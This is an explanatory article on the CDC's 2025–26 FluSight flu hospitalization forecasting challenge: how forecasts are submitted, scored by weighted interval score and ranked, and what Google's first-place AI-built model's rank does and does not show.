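# How Google's AI model came first in the CDC's 2025–26 flu hospitalization forecasts

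## What is the CDC's flu forecasting challenge?

On 30 September 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), which assesses the past season's forecasts of flu hospital admissions. The same day, Shamsi (2026) announced in a Google blog post, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, that the company's "science AI" model had forecast admissions best. The model, Google_SAI-FluEns, combines forecasting programs that an AI system wrote.

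FluSight is the CDC's yearly flu forecasting challenge. Every week from autumn to spring, teams from universities, companies and government agencies forecast how many flu patients hospitals in each state will admit in the weeks ahead. After the season, the CDC scores the forecasts against the actual counts. In 2025–26, 34 teams took part with 53 models. FluSight is a forecast hub, a shared platform where teams submit forecasts in one format, on one schedule, before anyone knows the outcome. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a similar German hub and gives two reasons for the format. Time-stamped forecasts in a standard layout let organisers compare models meaningfully and merge their predictions into a combined forecast. The CDC does both, and takes the numbers for its public messages from its combined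 forecast, the FluSight ensemble.

### From flu-like illness to hospital admissions

Ordinary surveillance counts illness that has already happened. When the CDC opened a public website for the forecasts in January 2016, it acknowledged in *Flu Activity Forecasting Website Launched* (2016) that its national tracking system lagged behind real-time flu activity. The lag matters because the timing and size of the flu season vary a good deal from year to year, so hospitals cannot rely on the previous season to plan for the next.

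In 2013 the CDC launched a public contest, the "Predict the Influenza Season Challenge", for the 2013–14 season. According to Route Fifty's *In search of better flu forecasting* (2016), entrants had to predict the season's timing, peak and intensity using both social media data and CDC surveillance data, and by 2016–17 the CDC was working with 21 research teams. The agency has repeated the exercise every year except 2020–21, when there was too little flu to produce stable forecasts, according to the March 2022 version of its *About Flu Forecasting*.

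Before the pandemic, the main forecasting target was influenza-like illness, meaning outpatient visits by people with flu-like symptoms, whether or not they had been tested for flu. COVID-19 made that measure a less reliable guide to flu. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that the pandemic changed people's habits of going to the doctor, and that the coronavirus kept circulating alongside flu, so a rise in flu-like illness no longer clearly indicated flu.

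During the pandemic, the federal health department built a reporting system to track COVID-19 in hospitals, which also collected laboratory-confirmed flu admissions. No earlier dataset had recorded these admissions systematically in all 50 states. The CDC's older hospital network, FluSurv-NET, covers only a subset of flu hospitalizations. In the 2021–22 season, FluSight switched its target to the weekly number of confirmed flu admissions, which has been its main target since.

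Forecasting models learn from past seasons, and since the switch every team has had few to learn from. By autumn 2025, the official series went back only to 2020–21, a season with hardly any flu, and the 2021–22 season began before hospitals were required to report flu. Modellers who want more history have to use older series, such as FluSurv-NET, that measure something slightly different.

### Where the counts come from

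Hospitals now send their figures to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), the CDC's reporting system for hospitals. Reporting of flu admissions became compulsory on 2 February 2022, in the middle of a season, and Mathis and colleagues note that this raised the number of reported admissions just as flu itself was increasing. A model trained on those weeks can easily mistake the increase in reporting for an increase in flu. In *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), the CDC leaves out data from 27 April to 31 October 2024 because compulsory reporting was paused. Hospitals had to report every week throughout the 2025–26 challenge.

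Hospitals are required to report their data, but the counts can still be incomplete. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), the CDC listed 26 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole as places where fewer than 80% of hospitals had supplied complete data for the latest week. The agency warned that low reporting could affect the validity of the forecasts.

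Late and corrected reports then change the published number, sometimes for weeks. These changes are called data revisions, and most were small in the first two seasons of the new target. Mathis and colleagues found that 94% of updates to the weekly counts of states and territories in 2021–22 changed them by fewer than ten admissions, as did 83% in 2022–23. Larger corrections were infrequent and often came within two weeks of first publication. But even a small revision can matter in a small state. If a state admits 30 flu patients in a week, nine more is a change of 30%. Hospitals also reported daily in those seasons, so the figures may not apply to 2025–26.

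Revisions matter because the CDC scores forecasts against a later version of the data than the one teams saw. For 2022–23, for example, it used the counts as they stood on 13 June 2023. A team that treats the newest count as final may start its forecast from the wrong number. One remedy is nowcasting, in which the model first estimates what the recent counts will be once late reports arrive, then forecasts from those estimates. The German hub adopted this step because all of its indicators were subject to revision.

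### One weekly round

The season's rules are in the CDC's public FluSight-forecast-hub repository, under the title *FluSight 2025-2026*. An earlier version gave 15 October 2025 as the start date, but the CDC later moved it to 19 November. The last deadline was 20 May 2026. The round of Wednesday 11 February 2026 shows how the weekly cycle works.

On Wednesday the CDC releases the newest admissions data. The 11 February release, for example, covered admissions through the week ending Saturday 7 February. Teams can use these counts for each jurisdiction, the counts from earlier seasons, the number of hospitals that reported, a separate series on flu visits to emergency departments, and any other data they choose. They must submit their forecasts by 11 pm Eastern Time the same day.

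Each submission takes its date from the Saturday after the deadline, the reference date, in this case 14 February. The horizon, the number of weeks ahead that a forecast looks, runs from that Saturday:

target week's end = reference date + horizon × 7 days

Horizon 0 is therefore the week ending 14 February, which is still under way when the team submits, and horizons 1, 2 and 3 are the weeks ending 21 February, 28 February and 7 March. Older publications count from the latest week of data, so they call the same four weeks one to four weeks ahead. Teams may also submit an estimate for the week already reported, horizon −1. The CDC does not score this estimate but encourages it as a check, since a model that gets an already reported number wrong probably has a calibration problem.

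The rules call for forecasts for the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the nation, a total of 53 series. For each series, a team submits a set of quantiles at each of four horizons. A quantile is a number of admissions paired with the probability that the outcome will be at or below it. If a team's 0.9 quantile for Ohio is 700, the team puts the chance of 700 admissions or fewer at 90%. Mathis and colleagues list the 23 quantile levels in the FluSight format as 0.01, 0.025, every step of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. Pairs of quantiles form prediction intervals, with the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles enclosing the 50% interval and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles enclosing the 95% interval. A full entry for one week therefore contains 53 × 4 × 23 = 4,876 numbers.

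Teams can skip places and horizons, but the CDC leaves a model out of the season's evaluation if it submitted less than 75% of the forecasts. Ten of the 2025–26 entries fell below that threshold. Teams can also choose to forecast the share of emergency department visits due to flu, the probability that admissions will rise, fall or hold steady, and the week and height of the season's peak. The CDC added the emergency department forecasts in 2025–26, partly so that it could use them as its public forecasts if the hospital data became unavailable or the admissions forecasts became less accurate.

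After the deadline, the CDC combines the forecasts into one and publishes it. On 11 February it had 37 eligible forecasts from 29 groups, including Google_SAI-FluEns. The combined forecast was that national flu hospital admissions would probably fall, with 4,100 to 24,000 expected in the week ending 28 February.

### The ensemble and the baseline

The CDC produces two forecasts of its own each week, and both serve later as yardsticks for everyone else's.

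The CDC builds the FluSight ensemble by taking the median of all eligible entries, equally weighted, for each jurisdiction, horizon and quantile level. Suppose five models put the 0.5 quantile for a state at 90, 100, 110, 130 and 400 admissions. The ensemble's value is 110, whereas the average would be 166. The median is appealing largely because one extreme entry hardly moves it. To be eligible, a forecast must arrive on time and contain all the quantiles, and the team must have agreed to its inclusion. Google's team had agreed, so the ensemble that people now compare with Google's model includes that model's own forecasts, as one of several dozen entries.

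The method has a known weakness at turning points. When admissions are climbing steeply and the models disagree about when the peak will come, a middle value falls between forecasts of further growth and forecasts of decline. Mathis and colleagues observe that most ensembles predict too little activity when flu is rising and too much when it is falling, and the CDC reported similar problems again during 2025–26.

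The baseline model is deliberately simple. Its median forecast for all four weeks is last week's number. If a state reported 200 admissions last week, the baseline's median is 200 for this week and each of the next three. To set the range around the median, the CDC takes all the week-to-week changes in the state's earlier data, counts each as both a rise and a fall, smooths their distribution, and cuts off anything that would make admissions negative. The baseline doesn't account for the season, the virus or any trend. It is still harder to beat than it looks, because in quiet periods admissions usually change little from one week to the next. In 2021–22, only six of the 23 models in the evaluation beat it. The CDC expresses every model's error score as a ratio to the baseline's.

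### The kinds of model that compete

The CDC sorts entries into statistical, mechanistic, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and ensemble models.

A statistical model looks for regularities in the numbers without describing how flu spreads. Delphi, the forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a compact example in its summary of the 2024–25 season. One of its models predicts a week's hospital admissions (H) from earlier admissions and from earlier flu visits to emergency departments (E):

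H(this week) ≈ a·H(1 week before) + b·H(2 weeks before) + c·E(1 week before) + d·E(2 weeks before)

Delphi estimates the weights a, b, c and d from past data. It also tried Google symptom-search data and wastewater measurements, and found that the emergency visit data improved its score most.

A mechanistic model simulates how a disease spreads. The classic version, SIR, divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). Each day about βSI/N people catch the virus and γI recover, where β measures how readily the virus spreads and γ how fast people get better. Infections grow as long as βS/N is larger than γ. Each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, so infections eventually peak and then fall. The approach is attractive because this peak follows from the equations, whereas a purely statistical model has to learn it from earlier seasons. To make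 a forecast, a team adjusts β and γ until the curve fits the admissions so far, then runs the model forward. One of the February 2026 entries, Cornell_JHU-hierarchSIR, is named after the method.

Machine learning models have far more adjustable parameters and rely on training to find useful patterns. One Health Trust, a research organisation that enters FluSight with Johns Hopkins University, describes a pair of neural networks in *Respiratory Illness Forecasts*. The first compresses past hospitalizations and related data into an internal summary, and the second uses that summary to forecast hospitalizations.

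An ensemble combines several models, and a single team can build one before the CDC combines the teams' forecasts. Delphi's entry of 21 November 2024 was an equal-weighted average of three simple models. By mid-January the group had changed the mixture three times. One entry in the final ranking can therefore reflect several methods used over one winter, and its rank depends partly on how well the team adjusted them.

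The labels for model types are approximate. In *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the CDC explains that it assigned them largely by searching the teams' model descriptions for key words, and then consulted the teams. It labeled a model mechanistic if the description included "SIR" or "compartment", and artificial intelligence or machine learning if it included "neural" or "Bayesian", though "Bayesian" also describes many conventional statistical models. A model that matched neither list of key words was labeled statistical, and one model could have several labels. The labels don't affect the scoring.

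Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons of submissions in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* and found that no type of model consistently beat the others. Statistical models generally did better in the years when teams forecast flu-like illness, but that advantage did not persist after the target changed to hospital admissions. Ensembles did better overall, and the CDC's own ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Accuracy also rose with the number of years a team had taken part, and this link was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may improve with practice, or weak teams may drop out sooner.

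## How are the forecasts scored and ranked?

A FluSight forecast consists of a median and a set of ranges around it, so a fair score has to assess the ranges as well as the median. A wide range is more likely to contain the outcome, but a forecast of 100 to 5,000 patients is of little use to a hospital. The CDC's main measure, the weighted interval score (WIS), combines the width of the ranges and the size of any misses into one number, and lower is better. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on using wastewater data in disease forecasts, describes WIS as the field's de facto standard.

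### The weighted interval score

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how the WIS works for forecasts in the quantile format. It builds on the interval score, which grades a single prediction interval:

interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here α is the probability that the outcome will fall outside the interval, which is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the outcome falls inside, the distance is zero and only the width counts. If it falls outside, each admission between the outcome and the nearer end of the interval adds 4 points for a 50% interval and 40 points for a 95% interval, so a miss is penalized more when the team expressed more confidence.

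The WIS then combines the median and all K intervals:

WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2 × interval score) over all intervals] ÷ (K + ½)

The 23 quantiles in a FluSight forecast make one median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%, so K is 11 and the divisor is 11.5. Every interval adds α/2 of its width to the sum, which is a quarter for the 50% interval and a fortieth for the 95% interval. An interval that misses also adds the full distance of the miss, because the weight α/2 cancels the multiplier 2/α.

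For example, suppose forecasts A and B both have a median of 1,000 admissions. A's 50% interval is 900–1,100 and its 95% interval is 700–1,300. B's intervals are much narrower, at 980–1,020 and 950–1,050. Each forecast has two intervals, so K is 2 and the divisor is 2.5.

| | A, if 1,200 are admitted | B, if 1,200 are admitted | A, if 1,000 are admitted | B, if 1,000 are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
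| Half the median's error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% interval score × 0.25 | 150 | 190 | 50 | 10 |
| 95% interval score × 0.025 | 15 | 152.5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 265 | 442.5 | 65 | 12.5 |
| WIS | 106 | 177 | 26 | 5 |

Most of the gap in the first two columns comes from the 95% intervals. With 1,200 admissions, B's interval is 100 wide and misses by 150, so its interval score is 100 + 40 × 150 = 6,100. A's interval is 600 wide but contains the outcome, so its interval score is just its width, 600.

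Because its ranges are narrower, B scores 21 points better than A when the median is exactly right and 71 points worse when the median is 200 off. B gets the better score only if admissions land between about 939 and 1,061. Narrow ranges can therefore help a team, but only if its forecasts are as accurate as the ranges imply. If a team went to the extreme of entering 1,000 for every quantile, its WIS would equal its error, which is 0 in the first case and 200 in the second. A's score of 106 is therefore as bad as that of a single-number forecast that missed by 106 admissions.

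The interval score is what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a team is deciding where to put the upper end of its 95% interval. Raising it by one admission always adds 1 point to the score, but it also takes off 40 points if the outcome is higher still. The change is worth making as long as the team thinks the chance of a higher outcome is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The team should therefore stop where that chance is exactly 2.5%, which is the 0.975 quantile the CDC asked for.

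Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight used a variant of the logarithmic score that added up the probability a team had given to the outcome and to values near it. Bracher and colleagues note that counting nearby values made the score easier to interpret but also improper. The ordinary logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, is proper, but quantiles alone are not enough to calculate it.

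The ordinary logarithmic score also gives no credit for near misses. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One is centred near 60, with a wide spread, and the other near 80, with a narrower spread. The logarithmic score slightly favours the first, because its wider spread leaves a little more probability for a number as high as 190. The WIS favours the second, which scores 88.9 against 105.3 for the first, according to the corrected figures in Bracher, Ray and colleagues' *Correction* (2022). If the count were hospital beds needed, a manager who prepared for the forecast's 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, both far short of 190. Bracher and colleagues concede that the harsher logarithmic score may be better where a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

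The WIS can also rank two models differently than a comparison of their medians would. Mathis and colleagues report that in 2021–22, the medians of a model called PSI-DICE had a slightly smaller error than the FluSight ensemble's (20.2 admissions against 20.8), but the ensemble had the better WIS (13.9 against 14.0).

### Comparing models that skipped weeks

The CDC ranks models by relative WIS rather than average WIS because the models have not all forecast the same things. Errors are largest around the peak, so a team that skipped those weeks would get a misleadingly good average.

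Mathis and colleagues calculated it by pairwise comparison, a method that Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) also use in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. For each pair of models, the evaluators take only the forecasts that both submitted and divide one model's average WIS by the other's. Each model then has a list of ratios, one for every rival, and the evaluators take their geometric mean: they multiply the M ratios together and take the Mth root. With an ordinary average, a model that scored twice as high as one rival and half as high as another would come out at 1.25, which is worse than average. The geometric mean is 1. Finally, they divide every model's result by the baseline's, so that the baseline itself gets exactly 1:

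relative WIS = geometric mean of the model's ratios ÷ geometric mean of the baseline's ratios

Suppose the baseline scores 10 in a quiet week and 100 in the peak week. Model X scores 8 and 80. Model Y scores 9 in the quiet week and has no forecast for the peak week. The plain averages are 55 for the baseline, 44 for X and 9 for Y, which makes Y look far better than it is because its average leaves out the peak. In the one week that all three forecast, Y did worse than X (9 ÷ 8 = 1.125) and only a little better than the baseline (9 ÷ 10 = 0.9). X's ratio to the baseline over both weeks is 44 ÷ 55 = 0.8. Counting each model's ratio to itself as 1, the geometric means of the ratios are 0.89 for X, 1.00 for Y and 1.12 for the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's figure gives a relative WIS of 0.80 for X and 0.90 for Y, which correctly ranks X ahead of Y.

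A relative WIS of 0.80 means an error score 20% below the reference model's, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the reference. In 2022–23 the best model, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had a relative WIS of 0.61 against the baseline, and the FluSight ensemble had 0.77. Measured against the ensemble, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH would have scored about 0.79, reducing its advantage from 39% to 21%. The CDC uses the baseline as its reference. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) uses a CDC ensemble, so its figures are not directly comparable with the CDC's.

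The CDC described a somewhat different calculation for 2023–24. It divided the geometric mean of a model's WIS by the geometric mean of the baseline's WIS for the corresponding forecasts, and its description didn't mention pairs of models. If the CDC took these means over the scores of individual forecasts, the method has a serious drawback, because a few very low scores can reduce a geometric mean so much that an overconfident forecast wins. For example, if 1,000 and 1,200 admissions each occur half the time, forecast A has the lower ordinary average, at 66 compared with 91 for B, but the overconfident forecast B has the lower geometric mean, at 30 compared with 52 for A.

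Ranking by the geometric mean of the scores is the same as ranking by the average of their logarithms. Bosse and colleagues warn against taking logarithms of scores because the result is no longer a proper score, and in their simulated example overconfident models did best. But the CDC cites their paper for its method, so the agency's short description may just be a loose summary of the pairwise procedure.

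### The 75% rule

When models are compared on shared forecasts, a team no longer benefits from skipping weeks that are hard for everyone, but it can still benefit from skipping weeks in which it expects to do worse than its rivals. The CDC's 75% minimum for submitted forecasts limits this.

Under this rule, a team could submit nothing for six of the 27 weekly deadlines in 2025–26 and stay above 75%. Six weeks would be enough to avoid the steepest part of a typical season. A model's rank is therefore worth reading together with the share of forecasts it submitted, which the CDC published beside the scores for 2023–24.

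The threshold can also exclude a model that did well when forecasting was hardest. From October 2022 to January 2023, as admissions rose sharply and then peaked, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of the outcomes. That model, LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment, had submitted too few forecasts to be in the season's ranking, according to Mathis and colleagues.

Models below the threshold can still affect the results indirectly, through the FluSight ensemble. The CDC left ten models out of its 2025–26 evaluation for falling below the threshold, but the ensemble had included all ten in the weeks when they submitted forecasts.

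### Admissions or logarithms

The evaluators must also decide whether to score the counts themselves, known as the natural scale, or their logarithms. An error of 100 admissions has the same weight everywhere on the natural scale, while the logarithmic scale weighs errors roughly in proportion to the count. To score on the logarithmic scale, the evaluators take the logarithm of every quantile and outcome, usually after adding 1 because zero has no logarithm, and then calculate the WIS as before.

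The table compares the two scales for a few invented cases, using only the error of the median to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Case | Median forecast | Admitted | Error in admissions | Error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 2,000 | 2,400 | 400 | 0.18 |
| Small state | 20 | 24 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Missed rise early in the season | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.68 |
| Missed fall after the peak | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 0.22 |
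| Very small count | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.69 |

The large state and the small state both admitted 20% more patients than forecast. When errors are measured in admissions, the large state's error counts a hundred times as much, so a model's average depends mostly on a few populous states. On a log scale, the two errors are nearly equal. The scale also affects which weeks matter. Measured in admissions, the missed fall after the peak is six times as bad as the missed rise, but on a log scale it is only a third as bad.

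Bosse and colleagues argue for scoring forecasts on a log scale because epidemics grow by multiplication. If 1,000 people are admitted, forecasts of 500 and 2,000 are both wrong by a factor of two. On the natural scale, the high forecast has twice the error of the low one, so underestimating growth is penalized less than overestimating it by the same amount. On the log scale, both errors are about 0.69. An error on this scale also equals the error in the average weekly growth rate since the last data point, multiplied by the number of weeks since then.

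The natural scale also has advantages. It measures errors in numbers of patients, which determine how many beds hospitals need. Bracher and colleagues see the greater weight the WIS gives to large numbers as an advantage, since it directs attention to the places and weeks that matter most for public health. Logarithms can give small errors too much weight. In the last row of the table, missing by two patients in a tiny state counts as much as forecasting 1,000 admissions in a large state that then has 2,000. Adding a number larger than 1 before taking logarithms would reduce the weight of such small errors, but the choice of that number would then influence the ranking. Bosse and colleagues recommend log-scale scores as a complement to scores on the natural scale.

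The choice between the natural and logarithmic scales can change a ranking, though the leaders often stay in place. Bosse and colleagues scored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on both scales, using forecasts for 32 locations made between March 2021 and December 2022. For a single forecast, the models usually ranked in a similar order on both scales. When scores were averaged over many places and dates, the models' relative scores differed considerably between scales, but the hub's ensemble stayed first on both. Mathis and colleagues made the same comparison for FluSight and found that the same five models led on both scales in each of the two seasons, with some changes of order among them in 2022–23. Lower in the rankings, the scale could matter a great deal. That season, JHU_IDD-CovidSP had a relative WIS of 1.88 on the natural scale, the worst of all the models, but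 0.82 on the logarithmic scale, which was better than the baseline. Very large misses in places or weeks with high counts would produce this pattern.

The CDC has moved from scoring forecasts on the natural scale to scoring them on a logarithmic scale. Mathis and colleagues, several of whom work at the agency, used the natural scale for their main results and logarithms as a check. For 2023–24, the CDC based its ranking on natural logarithms so that large jurisdictions would not dominate. Hines and colleagues also used relative WIS on the logarithmic scale in their review of the 2021–22 to 2024–25 seasons. The 2025–26 ranking very probably used this scale too, though this is an inference from the CDC's recent practice. If so, the first-place model had the smallest proportional errors across the states, but a different model could have had the smallest error in numbers of patients.

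Although the CDC scored forecasts on a logarithmic scale, it left national forecasts out of the 2023–24 ranking because national counts are so much larger than any state's. It also dropped the forecasts for Massachusetts from 9 December 2023 because it doubted the data.

### Coverage

The CDC's second measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a model's prediction intervals. About 95% of a model's 95% intervals should contain the outcome, as should about half of its 50% intervals. Much lower coverage means the model was overconfident. Coverage that is too high is also a fault, because the intervals were wider than necessary.

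In 2021–22, some models' prediction intervals were too narrow and others' were too wide. GH-Flusight's 95% intervals contained only 13% of the outcomes. UMass-trends_ensemble's 95% intervals contained 97%, close to the target, but its 50% intervals contained 71%. Overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. Mathis and colleagues rounded the upper quantiles up and the lower ones down when calculating these percentages, so that no outcome fell outside an interval by only a fraction of a patient.

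Coverage cannot replace the WIS, because a team can achieve good coverage with useless forecasts. If a model gave the same broad range every week, based on the spread of past seasons, that range might contain 95% of outcomes but give a hospital no information about the coming month. In 2023–24 the CDC found that models with high coverage often, but not always, had a low relative WIS. Coverage directly checks a team's stated confidence, which is hard to judge from a relative WIS of, say, 0.80.

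### What a season's average hides

Both measures are averages over thousands of forecasts, and a good average can include some very bad weeks. A health department that relied on the average would trust the forecasts too much in those weeks. In 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals for forecasts one week ahead contained 86% of outcomes over the whole season, a little below the intended 95%. In the worst week, in late November, when admissions were climbing steeply, they contained 29%. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the intervals contained 15% of outcomes in the worst week.

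Forecasts of other diseases show the same weakness. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) assessed about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. While cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than 50% of the time. Schienle found that forecasts for Germany's 2024–25 season were well calibrated overall, but many models predicted a curve that was too flat and turned down too early. They predicted that hospital cases of severe respiratory infection would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February.

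Averages over places also hide differences. In 2023–24, relative WIS was generally better in populous states such as Texas and California than in places with few people, such as Alaska. The FluSight ensemble's main strength is that it varies less than other models. In 2022–23, its relative WIS on the natural scale ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across the jurisdictions, while across all models it ranged from 0.32 to 12.35. Mathis and colleagues also ranked the models on each forecast separately. Seven models in 2021–22 and five in 2022–23 had most of their forecasts split between the best and worst quarters of the rankings. Such a model can have the same average as a consistently mediocre one, but relying on it for any particular state would be much riskier.

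A small number of cases can also produce much of the gap between two models' scores. When Bracher and Funk compared an earlier set of Google's COVID-19 forecasts with the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble, nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the difference in average WIS. They calculated the scores on the natural scale, where a few large errors weigh most.

It is also hard to tell whether a small gap between two models is more than luck. Forecasts for neighbouring states tend to go wrong together, as do those for successive weeks, so thousands of scores provide far less evidence than the same number of independent scores would. Bracher and colleagues point out that the Diebold-Mariano test, the usual statistical test for comparing two forecasters, has no widely accepted version that accounts for such links between places.

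## What did the CDC find, and where did Google's model come?

Google's model came first of the 39 models in the CDC's 2025–26 ranking, according to Shamsi's announcement. The CDC's own FluSight ensemble came seventh.

The CDC's ensemble did well to rank seventh out of 39, but six models did better over the season. The Google team's paper, *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026), reports that the team's combined forecasts "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus, another common winter infection). For flu, beating the CDC's ensemble put a model in the top six, and coming first meant beating the other five as well.

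Twelve of the 39 models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. A model can be far ahead of the baseline on average and still do worse than it in one small state, so first place overall doesn't establish that Google's model was among the twelve.

Shamsi's headline gives the rank of Google's model but not its margin over the others. Suppose the top three models had relative WIS values of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.70 against the baseline. The first would be clearly better than the third, but its lead over the second could easily be luck.

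### Which models and forecasts counted

The CDC gives the forecasting period as 22 November 2025 (the reference date of the first round) to 20 May 2026 (the last deadline). The evaluation covers the 50 states, Washington DC and the nation, but not Puerto Rico, although the rules also requested forecasts for it. Over 27 weekly rounds, a model that forecast everything in the evaluation would have produced 27 × 52 × 4 = 5,616 forecasts.

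Teams submitted 53 models, of which 39 qualified. Ten of the other 14 fell below the 75% minimum, and the remaining four presumably did not contribute to the ensemble.

Some of the ten models were probably not meant to cover the whole country. In the CDC's charts for the final round, the California health department's model appears under California but not under Arizona or Florida. Such a model might have been the best in the places it covered, but the ranking would not show that. A model from the CDC's own Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics also fell below the threshold.

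Google's entry was much more complete. Google Research (2026) reported in April that the company had submitted forecasts for every state and horizon in every week since the challenge opened. If so, Google did not get its rank by skipping difficult weeks.

However, Google's team may have skipped the national forecast. In the final round's charts, Google_SAI-FluEns appears for the states and Washington DC but not for the nation. If the team did the same all season, it forecast 51 of the 52 places, or 98%, which is far above the minimum, and its first place is based only on those forecasts. Leaving out the national forecast probably made little difference to the rank, since the pairwise method compares two models only on forecasts they both made, and the CDC's 2023–24 ranking ignored national forecasts.

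Google had a second flu model. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), the Carnegie Mellon group's page tracking the accuracy of FluSight entries, lists Google_SAI-FluBoostQR alongside Google_SAI-FluEns. Having two models gave Google two chances of coming first, but other teams also had several entries. Georgia Tech and Northern Arizona University, for example, each had three or more on Delphi's list.

### Two accounts of the same ranking

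Google's post came out a few hours after the CDC's evaluation. The CDC's opening summary gives the ensemble's seventh place and its record against the baseline, then notes that forecasts got worse around periods of rapid change. It does not mention Google. Shamsi's headline is that Google's AI "ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations", and the post's summary line attributes the finding to the CDC.

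Both accounts can be right because the CDC and Google are asking different questions. The CDC needs to know how well its public forecast performed. It chose to publish the ensemble before anyone could know which model would finish first, so the ensemble's rank is a fair measure of the forecast the public received. Google wants to show what its technology can do. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (2026), Dorfman and Brenner announced that Google was gradually opening access to a research tool based partly on ERA, the AI system behind its flu forecasts.

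Google's first place was no surprise by September. In April, Google Research reported that the company's forecasts had been at or near the top of public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs those leaderboards. He also consults on Google's project and co-wrote the paper by Martinson and colleagues. On 19 May, Dorfman and Brenner reported that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy of the season for all three viruses.

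The CDC's ranking is better evidence than either of these reports because the CDC organised the contest and its ranking covers the complete season. Dorfman and Brenner published their results a day before the last deadline, when the outcomes for the final forecasts, which ran through the week ending 13 June, were not yet complete. The forecasts and hospital counts are public, so others can repeat Reich's calculations, which reduces the concern about his role.

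The figures in Google's May chart are also not directly comparable with the CDC's, because Google set the ensemble, rather than the baseline, at a relative WIS of 1. The chart showed only the best of the other research groups' models, so it did not show how far Google's model was ahead of a typical entry.

### What the first place covers

The ranking covers only forecasts of weekly flu hospital admissions in the 2025–26 season. It doesn't include the forecasts Google submitted to the CDC's separate hubs for COVID-19 and RSV.

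FluSight had another target in 2025–26, the percentage of emergency department visits due to flu. The CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* gives state predictions for the current week and the next two. On 30 September, the CDC said its evaluation of these forecasts was forthcoming. A model that predicted admissions well would not necessarily predict this percentage well, because the percentage also depends on how many people come to emergency departments for other reasons. It can fall while the number of flu patients is still rising.

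An overall rank also combines forecasts for the current week with forecasts for three weeks later. The current week is easier to forecast because the newest admissions data are only a few days old. A model could rank first overall by estimating the current week very well, even if another model gives hospitals a better idea of the month ahead.

A model's rank can depend on which score is used. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its flu model, UNC_IDD-InfluPaint, came first of 36 models in the previous season, 2024–25, on average WIS and on the average error of its medians, but 11th on relative WIS.

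Delphi uses another measure, WIS divided by population, so an error of 100 admissions in a state of 10 million people counts the same as an error of 10 in a state of one million. Like a logarithmic scale, this keeps the largest states from dominating the average, but it still gives more weight to weeks with many admissions. A model that forecasts the peak best might therefore do better on Delphi's measure than on a logarithmic one.

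### A moderate season with a very high peak

Flu hospitalizations began to increase in mid-November 2025 and peaked in the week ending 27 December, when hospitals admitted more than 40,000 flu patients. The CDC's preliminary assessment was that the season was moderate. But in its *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for mid-February, the peak weekly hospitalization rate was the second highest since the 2010–11 season, and the highest for children under 18. These rates come from FluSurv-NET, the older network that covers only some hospitals, but they peaked in the same week.

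By May, the CDC estimated that flu had caused at least 32 million illnesses, 380,000 hospitalizations and 24,000 deaths since October, according to IZ Summit Partners' vaccination newsletter, *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026). The peak week alone accounted for about a tenth of those hospitalizations, so much depended on forecasting a few weeks correctly. That share is rough because the weekly number is a count and the season total is an estimate.

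The winter wave was mostly influenza A(H3N2). Of the 1,193 H3N2 samples the CDC had analysed genetically by mid-February, 92.1% belonged to one branch, subclade K. A second wave, of influenza B, peaked in March, according to a CDC talk that IZ Summit Partners summarised in September, and rates of type B were higher among people aged 5 to 24. That age group usually has few flu hospitalizations, so the second wave may have affected admissions less than it affected overall illness.

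In August 2025, the CDC published an outlook for the coming season of flu, COVID-19 and RSV. Its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* later found that the overall peak was within the expected range, but that the individual diseases did not behave as experts had anticipated. The weekly forecasters received new data every Wednesday, but they too had trouble predicting the flu wave.

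### The missed turns in December and January

Neither the 50% nor the 95% intervals of the ensemble's national forecasts captured the increase in hospitalizations in late December or the decrease in mid-January. Ensembles tend to miss rapid changes in flu activity.

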